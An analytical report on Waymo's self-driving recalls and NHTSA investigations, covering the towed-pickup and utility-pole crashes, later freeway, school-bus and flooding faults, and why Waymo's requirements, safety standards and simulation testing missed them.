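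By then NHTSA had collected 367 reports, including 109 of crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints. NHTSA had asked Waymo to search three years of its records, under a definition broad enough to include traffic violations that caused no harm, so the increase from 31 incidents does not show that Waymo's driving had become much worse. Waymo reported no injuries in the pole crash or the 16 barrier collisions, so the injury must have happened in another crash.

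These totals show little about how the two 2024 faults compare with the rest. They do not separate poles from parked cars, show how many incidents involved towed objects, or include the mileage figures that NHTSA had requested. Shepardson's account of the agency's reasons does not mention the tree.

The two recalls also covered only part of what NHTSA had set out to investigate. They addressed collisions with poles and barriers, but not driving in opposing lanes, entering construction zones or mishandling traffic control devices. NHTSA may have concluded from the data that these behaviors were too rare or too mild to count as defects. But the 2024 list had included a Waymo car driving through an unpaved area during road work, and an incident at a freeway on-ramp detour that involved blocking the road or stopping inside a coned area. Construction zones became a much bigger problem for Waymo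 when its cars started driving on freeways.

### Five more recalls

Waymo filed five more recalls between December 2025 and November 2026:

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then moved off too early | New software, installed before filing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Limits on where and when the cars drive; the final remedy was still in development at filing |
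| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones at speed | New software, installed by June 29 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | Unfinished; no freeway driving in the meantime |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | New software, installed by November 6 |

None of these recalls concerns a towed vehicle or a pole, but some of the faults have a similar structure.

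The school bus fault is the closest to the one behind the towed-truck collisions, because it also involved predicting other vehicles' behavior. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

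The fault also partly resembled the pole fault, because the planner gave too little weight to staying stopped for a school bus. With enough weight, the car would have stayed still despite the wrong prediction. Waymo's remedy addressed this part by stopping the ADS from prioritizing clearing the way over remaining stopped.

Waymo dated this fault to a particular software release, which it had not done for either of its 2024 faults. Cruise had done the same for its articulated bus fault in 2023. Waymo also described the mechanism in much more detail than in 2024, but again left the field for the cause blank.

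The school bus recall also matters because its remedy may not have worked. NHTSA had been investigating since October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. In its opening notice, the agency said the car passed the bus's crossing arm near children who were getting off. Waymo finished installing the new software on November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

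NHTSA found that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after November 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

The incident rate could have fallen even with a majority of incidents after the fix, because the cars drove for much longer with the new software than with the faulty release. Waymo deployed the August release widely in mid-September 2025 and finished replacing it about two months later. The query opened almost 12 months after that. If all the incidents came from this period and half of them followed the fix, the monthly rate would have fallen by about four-fifths. The actual split is not public, and the schools' summer break would make the improvement smaller. Still, Waymo had told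 NHTSA that the update addressed the problem, and a car that passes even a few stopped school buses puts children at risk.

This is a warning about the 2024 remedies too, because Waymo published no test results for either of them.

The flooded-road fault is more like the pole fault, because the problem again lay in how the car responded to a hazard it had already detected. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected that the water might be impassable, but the car drove into it at reduced speed.

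Waymo responded much more cautiously than in December 2023, when it kept its service running while engineers worked on the towing fault. On the day of the flood, it stopped its cars from driving where and when high-speed roads were more likely to be flooded. It also paused service in San Antonio (Transport Topics, 2026). These limits narrow the operational design domain and, like the map line in front of a pole, don't depend on the car assessing the hazard correctly. But they don't fix how the car assesses it, and NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

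### Repeated failures in freeway construction zones

The freeway recalls are the clearest example of how one weakness can affect many cars at once. On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, as another had done eight days earlier. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

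Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) again describes two possible faults. The system either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first is a perception problem, unlike either of the 2024 faults as Waymo described them. The second resembles the alley collision with the pole in that the planner weighed risks badly, but Waymo attributed that collision to the value perception had given the pole and did not describe any competing hazard.

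The events were also clustered, like the two collisions with the pickup. When a fleet of several thousand cars uses a busy freeway, there are many more chances for cars to make the same mistake than when one tow truck crosses Phoenix.

After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. Its cars entered the Bay Area zones the following month. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16, and started returning to freeways on June 25.

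Waymo faced much the same problem a third time in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, noted that the last three came days after a November 6 update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

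California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. They may not all share one cause, since a car can miss a closure sign, misread a row of cones or move into a closed lane to avoid something else. But after each round of changes, cars could still enter a closed lane in some way, and Waymo learned of this from new incidents on the road.

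The other November recall was for intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car presumably stopped acting on the signal when it could no longer see the officer. The collision is closer to Cruise's 2023 crash, when the front of an articulated bus disappeared behind the rear section and the software made the wrong assumption about what it could not see, than to the one with the pole, which stood in plain view.

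### Looking for another towed vehicle or pole

Crash reports are a more direct test of the two 2024 remedies. Waymo cars have had other contacts with towed vehicles, but three of these, which Platform Aeronaut reprints from NHTSA's data, were quite different from the December 2023 collisions.

In one, a Waymo car was waiting behind a pickup that had stopped in the lane with an enclosed car trailer whose lift gate was down. The Waymo car moved right to pass, and its front left tire touched the corner of the gate. This was the Waymo car's mistake, and as with the towed pickup, it hit a part of the vehicle that stuck out in an unusual way. But the trailer was stationary, so the car did not need to predict its motion. It may have failed to detect the lowered gate, misjudged the gap, or treated the gate as something it could drive over.

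In the other two cases, the trailer hit the Waymo car. A pickup changing lanes pulled an enclosed trailer into the side of a Waymo car that had already stopped to let it merge. A camping trailer came loose from another pickup and rolled downhill into a Waymo car that had already stopped to yield. Stopping in these situations is roughly what a careful driver would do. Neither trailer was being towed at a persistent angle with its wheels turned.

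No repeat is known, which is mildly encouraging because Waymo's cars have driven much farther since 2023. NHTSA put their total at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and their weekly mileage that autumn at about 2 million. At a rough rate of one such truck per 8 million miles, the fleet would have encountered 11 or 12 more between the collisions and July 2025. Several more collisions would have been likely if the old fault had remained.

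That rate is based on a single truck, though, so the true rate could be far lower. At the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval, the fleet would be expected to meet only about 0.3 more pickups towed this way over the same distance. If it met none, it would have no more collisions of this kind whether or not the remedy worked.

A similar incident could also be hard to find. NHTSA's crash form does not identify vehicles towed at an angle, so a search depends on the written narrative, which companies can claim is confidential. Crash reports also omit near misses, such as the one with the towed tree, which NHTSA knew of from a video on Instagram.

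The best broad evidence on pole collisions comes from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). Jang analyzed the crash reports of every company that files them, up to August 2026. In 59 of the 2,653 incidents, the report listed a fixed object, pole or tree as what the car hit. Jang also compared driverless cars' crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was smaller for driverless cars, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to compare.

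This fits Waymo's older claim that its cars rarely hit fixed objects, but it does not show whether the software fix for poles worked. Jang compared the mix of crashes, not the number per mile, so the share of single-vehicle crashes could be small partly because there were many other crashes. The 59 cases include other companies' cars, cars with a human supervisor, and crashes from before the recall, so they cannot show whether a Waymo car has hit another pole since June 2024.

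A long run without a pole collision would be only modest evidence that the software handles poles safely, as it was before May 2024. If the software still gave some poles a low damage score, the new map lines could hide the problem until a car tried to pull over beside a pole that had no map line.

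## What requirements, data and tests had covered before each crash

Waymo had approved the software involved in both crashes for use without a driver. Its engineers installed a fix on the first cars within nine days of each crash, which raises the question of why nobody had found the fault earlier. The most charitable explanation is that both situations were new, and no requirement or dataset had included them.

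Waymo's requirements and training data are not public, so outsiders can't check this directly. They can get part of the way by asking three questions about each crash. Some of the answers are on the record, and the rest are inferences:

| Question | Crash | On the record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a requirement cover it? | Pickup | Waymo judged its software on avoiding crashes | No requirement dealt with this kind of tow |
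| | Pole | Waymo reported the crash as inside the ODD, and mentioned map specifications for poles | Waymo required its cars to avoid fixed objects |
| Did the data contain it? | Pickup | Waymo's cars had driven at least 27 million miles | They had recorded very few such tows, perhaps none |
| | Pole | Waymo had a map of the alley | Its recordings were full of poles |
| Would a test have shown it? | Pickup | Waymo could stage scenes on a test track or build them in simulation | Yes, if someone had thought of it |
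| | Pole | The same | Yes, and several fairly routine tests might have |

### General duties and specific tests

Waymo almost certainly had a requirement broad enough to cover both crashes. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) lists avoiding crashes as one of three capabilities on which the company evaluated its driving software, along with completing trips and following traffic rules. Collisions with a pickup and a pole fall under crash avoidance, however unusual the circumstances.

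Avoiding fixed objects must have been a high priority. Schwall and colleagues grouped collisions with fixed objects with rollovers and cars leaving the road. In human driving, that group made up 27 percent of fatal collisions on American city roads with speed limits up to 45 mph.

Nobody can test every situation that such a broad requirement covers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo attaches measurable checks to each requirement and treats the requirement as verified when the software passes them. A requirement not to hit other vehicles might have hundreds of checks, with cars that brake, cut in or stop without warning. Software could pass them all and still mishandle a pickup towed at an angle. Most likely, one of Waymo's requirements applied to the pickup, but none of that requirement's checks included a vehicle towed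 that way.

That explanation works less well for the pole. Waymo reported the crash as inside the ODD, so it had accepted that its cars could drive in the alley. The ODD had also been growing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a taxi service whose ODD excluded parking lots, but by late 2023 the ODD included them. Parking lots and alleys have more places than ordinary streets where no curb separates the car from something solid. Favarò and colleagues write that the number and type of requirements depend on the context, which includes where the software will drive. Anyone comparing this alley with an ordinary street would have noticed the poles, because they lined both sides at road level.

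Waymo may even have had a written rule for this arrangement. If its map specifications for poles predated the crash, a requirement had covered the pole and the map of the alley violated it. Waymo started producing map updates on the day of the crash, which is weak evidence that the rule already existed, since a company would probably need longer to agree on a new one. But the first updates may have covered only that alley, and the general rule may have come later.

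### What the safety standards ask for

Several published standards could have prompted Waymo to look for these situations. The standards are voluntary in the United States and mostly describe how a company should look for hazards, so they offer limited help in identifying specific ones, such as utility poles.

The most relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. ISO (2022) attributes these hazards to gaps in the specification or to inadequate system performance. Both Waymo crashes fit this description, since neither involved a reported failure of a sensor, brake or computer.

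ISO 21448 separates known scenarios from unknown ones. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, by the automotive testing standards body ASAM, a company must show that its system behaves safely in the known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unsafe scenarios that nobody has identified.

The towed pickup was probably an unknown scenario until December 11, 2023. The ISO standard allows some unknown scenarios to remain if the risk is low enough. The pole is much harder to put in that category, because pulling over near a fixed object is an ordinary part of driving a taxi. The standard's table of contents also lists separate headings for verifying sensing and planning under the clause on known scenarios. A company could follow the standard and still fail to anticipate the pickup, but if it failed to anticipate the pole, it had probably missed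 something in the part of the work it understood best.

ISO 34503, published four months before the first crash, gives companies a common way to describe an ODD, using a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions (ISO, 2023). The headings ISO lists include the edge of the drivable area, basic road structures and traffic agents. None of these mentions poles or towed vehicles, but they seem broad enough to cover a pole, a tow truck and an alley without a curb. A company that used the standard to describe the alley would at least have had to consider what kind of edge the alley had.

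UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), comes closest to a checklist. It requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe, and provides long lists of prompts for writing one. In a later edition, UL warns that the lists are not exhaustive and that design teams should add whatever their own operational design domain (ODD) calls for. A missing prompt would therefore not excuse overlooking a pole in an alley that Waymo had chosen to serve.

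ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training data, came out in December 2024, too late for either case.

### Familiar objects in a new combination

Waymo's cars had certainly recorded tow trucks. Webb and colleagues report that the company had driven over 20 million self-driving miles by September 2020, nearly all with a trained operator on board. Adding the driverless miles up to October 2023 brings the total to at least 27 million, not counting supervised driving between those dates.

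It is much less clear whether those miles included a pickup towed with its wheels turned. At the crude rate of one per 8 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met three or four on average, with a 97 percent chance of meeting at least one. At the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval, about one per 300 million miles, that chance drops to around 8 percent.

Having a similar towed pickup in the data might not have helped. If a test car had followed one at a safe distance, the recording would have shown a few uneventful seconds of traffic, and nobody would have had a reason to examine it closely. Three or four such examples among many millions would barely have affected training.

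Missing data is a poor explanation for the utility pole crash. Utility poles are common in cities, so Waymo's recordings must have included many of them, though they may have had few examples of drivers braking for one. Waymo also had a map of the alley where the crash happened.

A more careful claim is that the objects were familiar and only their combination was new. Webb and colleagues distinguish an edge case, in which one condition is at an extreme, from a corner case, in which several are outside the normal range. The pickup was arguably a corner case because its wheels were sharply turned, its body was across two lanes, and the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane.

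With 50 kinds of object, 20 positions in or near the lane, 10 road layouts and 10 maneuvers by the car itself, there are 100,000 combinations, without counting differences in speed, light or weather. Kusano and colleagues call this the "parameter explosion" problem and consider it worse in cities than on highways. No company can test every combination, but the careful version of the claim is also rather too easy to satisfy, because almost any crash is unprecedented if you describe it in enough detail.

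The combination of pickup and tow truck mattered because the tow made the pickup move in a way it could not have moved on its own wheels, so software that handled pickups and tow trucks correctly on their own could still handle the pair incorrectly.

In the alley, by contrast, the combination of conditions exposed a fault that already existed. A pole is equally solid with or without a curb in front of it, and whether the car is pulling over or driving past. The missing map line, the pullover and the empty ground around the pole removed the other reasons for the car to stay clear, so avoiding the pole depended on a damage score that was already wrong.

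Even for the pickup, novelty is only a partial excuse, since the cars could have slowed down for it without understanding towing.

### How far a fleet must drive to meet a rare situation

Waymo called the tow "exceptionally rare" without giving a rate. Suppose that a situation comes up at random, on average once every $r$ miles. The chance that a fleet meets it at least once in $m$ miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-m/r}$$

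For a 95 percent chance, $e^{-m/r}$ has to fall to 0.05, so

$$m = r \ln 20 \approx 3r$$

If the situation comes up once in 10 million miles, the fleet must drive about 30 million miles to be likely to encounter it. At the 800,000 miles a month that Waymo was driving in the winter of 2023–24, this would have taken about three years. By late October 2024, the company's paid trips covered a million miles a week, according to ABC15's *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?* At that rate, it would take about seven months. Waymo finds such faults sooner as its fleet grows, but more cars are running the faulty software when it finds them.

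Meeting the situation once may not reveal the fault either. If the software fails in only one encounter out of ten, the fleet needs to drive ten times as far, or 300 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported a total of nearly 200 million driverless miles that February. If the fault had been present for all of those miles, the chance of seeing it at least once would have been about 86 percent.

The situations are also common as a group, even though each one is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 different kinds, and each comes up once in 10 million miles on average. A fleet would then encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 30 million miles, it would still not have encountered about 50 of the kinds, and it would have about five encounters with those in the next million miles.

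Engineers don't know how many kinds there are, but they can estimate how often new ones will appear. The Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven. In this example, there would be about 149 such kinds after 30 million miles, which gives about five new kinds per million miles and matches the true figure.

Favarò and colleagues list, among Waymo's release criteria, the rate at which the company discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A falling rate is good evidence that fewer remain to be found, but only if people recognize new scenarios. They probably wouldn't count a recording of a vehicle being towed at an angle if nothing went wrong in it.

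This arithmetic is a reasonable defense of Waymo in the case of the towed pickup. Waymo could not make such trucks appear on public roads, and before December 2023 it may not have encountered one, or may have done so without anyone noticing.

Rarity is a much weaker defense for the pole collision. Waiting for one to happen on the road could have taken just as long, but Waymo could have tested for it in simulation, because the poles were stationary, the company had maps of the areas where they stood, and its own software chose the path for pulling over. If a service area had 50,000 poles within a car's reach, simulating a 30-meter pullover beside every one would take less than 1,000 miles of simulated driving. Waymo was already simulating millions of miles a day in 2020, according to Webb and colleagues.

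### How the faults passed Waymo's tests

After reading the recall report on the pole collision, Koopman asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo does not appear to have replied publicly, but its papers describe its methods in enough detail to suggest where the faults could have gone undetected.

Webb and colleagues describe a process that began with hazard analysis, in which engineers worked out what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Engineers then ran the software through scenarios taken from recordings of public roads and test tracks or created in simulation. Finally, they estimated how the software would perform without a driver by replaying old recordings with the new software and by letting it drive on public roads with a trained operator in the car. When the operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have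 happened otherwise.

Hazard analysis was probably the best chance to find the problem behind the utility pole crash beforehand. Maps go out of date, so an obvious question is what happens when a hard road edge is missing from one. Answering it would have led analysts to the damage score, and then to whether the score was right. Webb and colleagues valued STPA, a form of hazard analysis, because it can reveal dangerous interactions between parts of a complex system. The alley crash involved such an interaction, between the map and the damage score. Perhaps nobody analyzed this interaction, or somebody did and assumed that the score was right.

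Waymo's collision avoidance tests would have done little to reveal either fault. Kusano and colleagues tested how the software responds when another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. They compared it with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. This is a demanding standard, because the model prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk in reconstructions of fatal crashes. A utility pole doesn't move, so the alley crash apparently fell outside these tests. The pickup was at most a borderline case, because the cars probably needed only to slow down a little.

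The scoring could also have hidden a single bad result. Kusano and colleagues did not think it practical to outperform the model in every variation, so they set minimum scores for groups of related scenarios. Failing one scenario with a crookedly towed vehicle would hardly have changed the score of a large group of slow-vehicle scenarios.

Replaying recorded drives can cover enormous distances, but it does not add tow trucks that were missing from the recordings. A replay could have exposed the pole fault if the new software chose to pull over beside a pole with no map line and the simulator counted the contact as a collision. If the simulator had used the damage score to decide which contacts to count, it would have repeated the software's mistake. There is no public evidence that it used the score this way, and Schwall and colleagues counted even minor contacts in their 2020 study.

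Koopman suspected that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the pullover exposed the fault. He drew the broader lesson that companies have to validate every mode of operation, because problems often appear in the unusual ones. The criticism is, if anything, stronger here, because a taxi pulls over at least twice on every ride. One supervised pullover beside such a pole might have revealed the fault, since the operator would have braked and Waymo could then have simulated the collision. Waymo has not made public how often its operators tried pullovers in alleys.

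It is fair to allow for hindsight, since the test that would have caught a problem is easy to name after a crash. A day of testing with a tow truck on a track would have cost little, but someone would first have had to think of turning the towed pickup's wheels.

Engineers could have found the fault behind the pole crash by switching off one safeguard at a time, without having to imagine the alley. If they had deleted the hard road edges from a copy of the map and simulated ordinary pullovers, the cars would probably have started hitting any poles with low damage scores. By Koopman's reading of the recall report, every pole had a low score.

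Koopman also told ABC15 that a system trained on examples often has "false confidence" when it encounters something it has no example of. That may be what happened with the pickup, but it doesn't fit the pole collision well, at least by Koopman's account, in which the car recognized the pole correctly.

### The release criteria of 2025

Favarò and colleagues published twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. Several address the kind of gap that might explain these crashes. For example, the company looks for missing or poorly covered requirements by comparing how the software should behave with how it does behave, on the road or in simulation. It also rates bugs by the worst outcome they could plausibly have, so a bug that makes a car hit a pole at 8 mph should be rated as one that might have caused a faster collision.

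Another criterion limits unnecessary stops and slowdowns. Software that avoided poles by braking for any object, even a leaf, would fail it, but the criterion also gives engineers a reason to let cars ignore objects that look harmless.

Waymo did not defend itself in either recall report by saying that no requirement covered the crash. That would have been an odd defense, because Waymo's process treats a missing requirement as a risk to look for.

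It is unclear how much of this was new in 2025. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo's internal use of the criteria had been reasonably stable, and they build on the company's 2020 methods and its published 2023 approach to safety cases. Some of the criteria probably applied when Waymo approved the software involved in each crash, and if so, applying them did not reveal either fault. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how a release with one of these faults would have scored.

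The Safety Board makes the final decision and can also limit a release's mileage and introduce it to the fleet in stages. Staged release is a good way to catch common faults before they reach every car, but it does little about rare ones. If the first stage lasts 100,000 miles, there is a 1 percent chance of meeting a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a public summary of the criteria, states that the company needs confidence that its system can handle "rare, high-risk scenarios". Both 2024 recalls followed minor collisions. A process that concentrates on severe injuries, as it probably should, could give the faults behind such collisions less attention unless somebody asks what they would cause at a higher speed.

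### Generating scenes the fleet has never met

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes the company's cars have never recorded. This reduces the need to wait for rare encounters. The simulator is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and traffic, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

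A tool like this could have been very useful for the towed pickup. From one video of a crooked tow, engineers might generate hundreds of versions with different steer angles, lanes and speeds, instead of driving 30 million miles to find a second example. They would still have to come across such a video or think to ask for the scenario.

The simulated pickup would also have to move realistically. A simulation model trained mostly on ordinary traffic might show the pickup swinging back into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer would. Prediction software that made the same error would then pass the test. Waymo's announcement does not include measurements of how well the simulator reproduces unusual motion.

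The new simulator would have added much less for the pole crash. Waymo could already build simulated scenes in 2020, and a car pulling over beside a pole is hardly unusual.

Being able to simulate a hazard also doesn't guarantee that the cars will handle it. The February announcement included a simulated suburban cul-de-sac under standing flood water. In April, a Waymo car drove into the flooded road in San Antonio after detecting that the water might be impassable. The simulated street was a different kind of road, and Waymo did not describe how its software had handled it, but the company had already thought of flooding and could simulate it.
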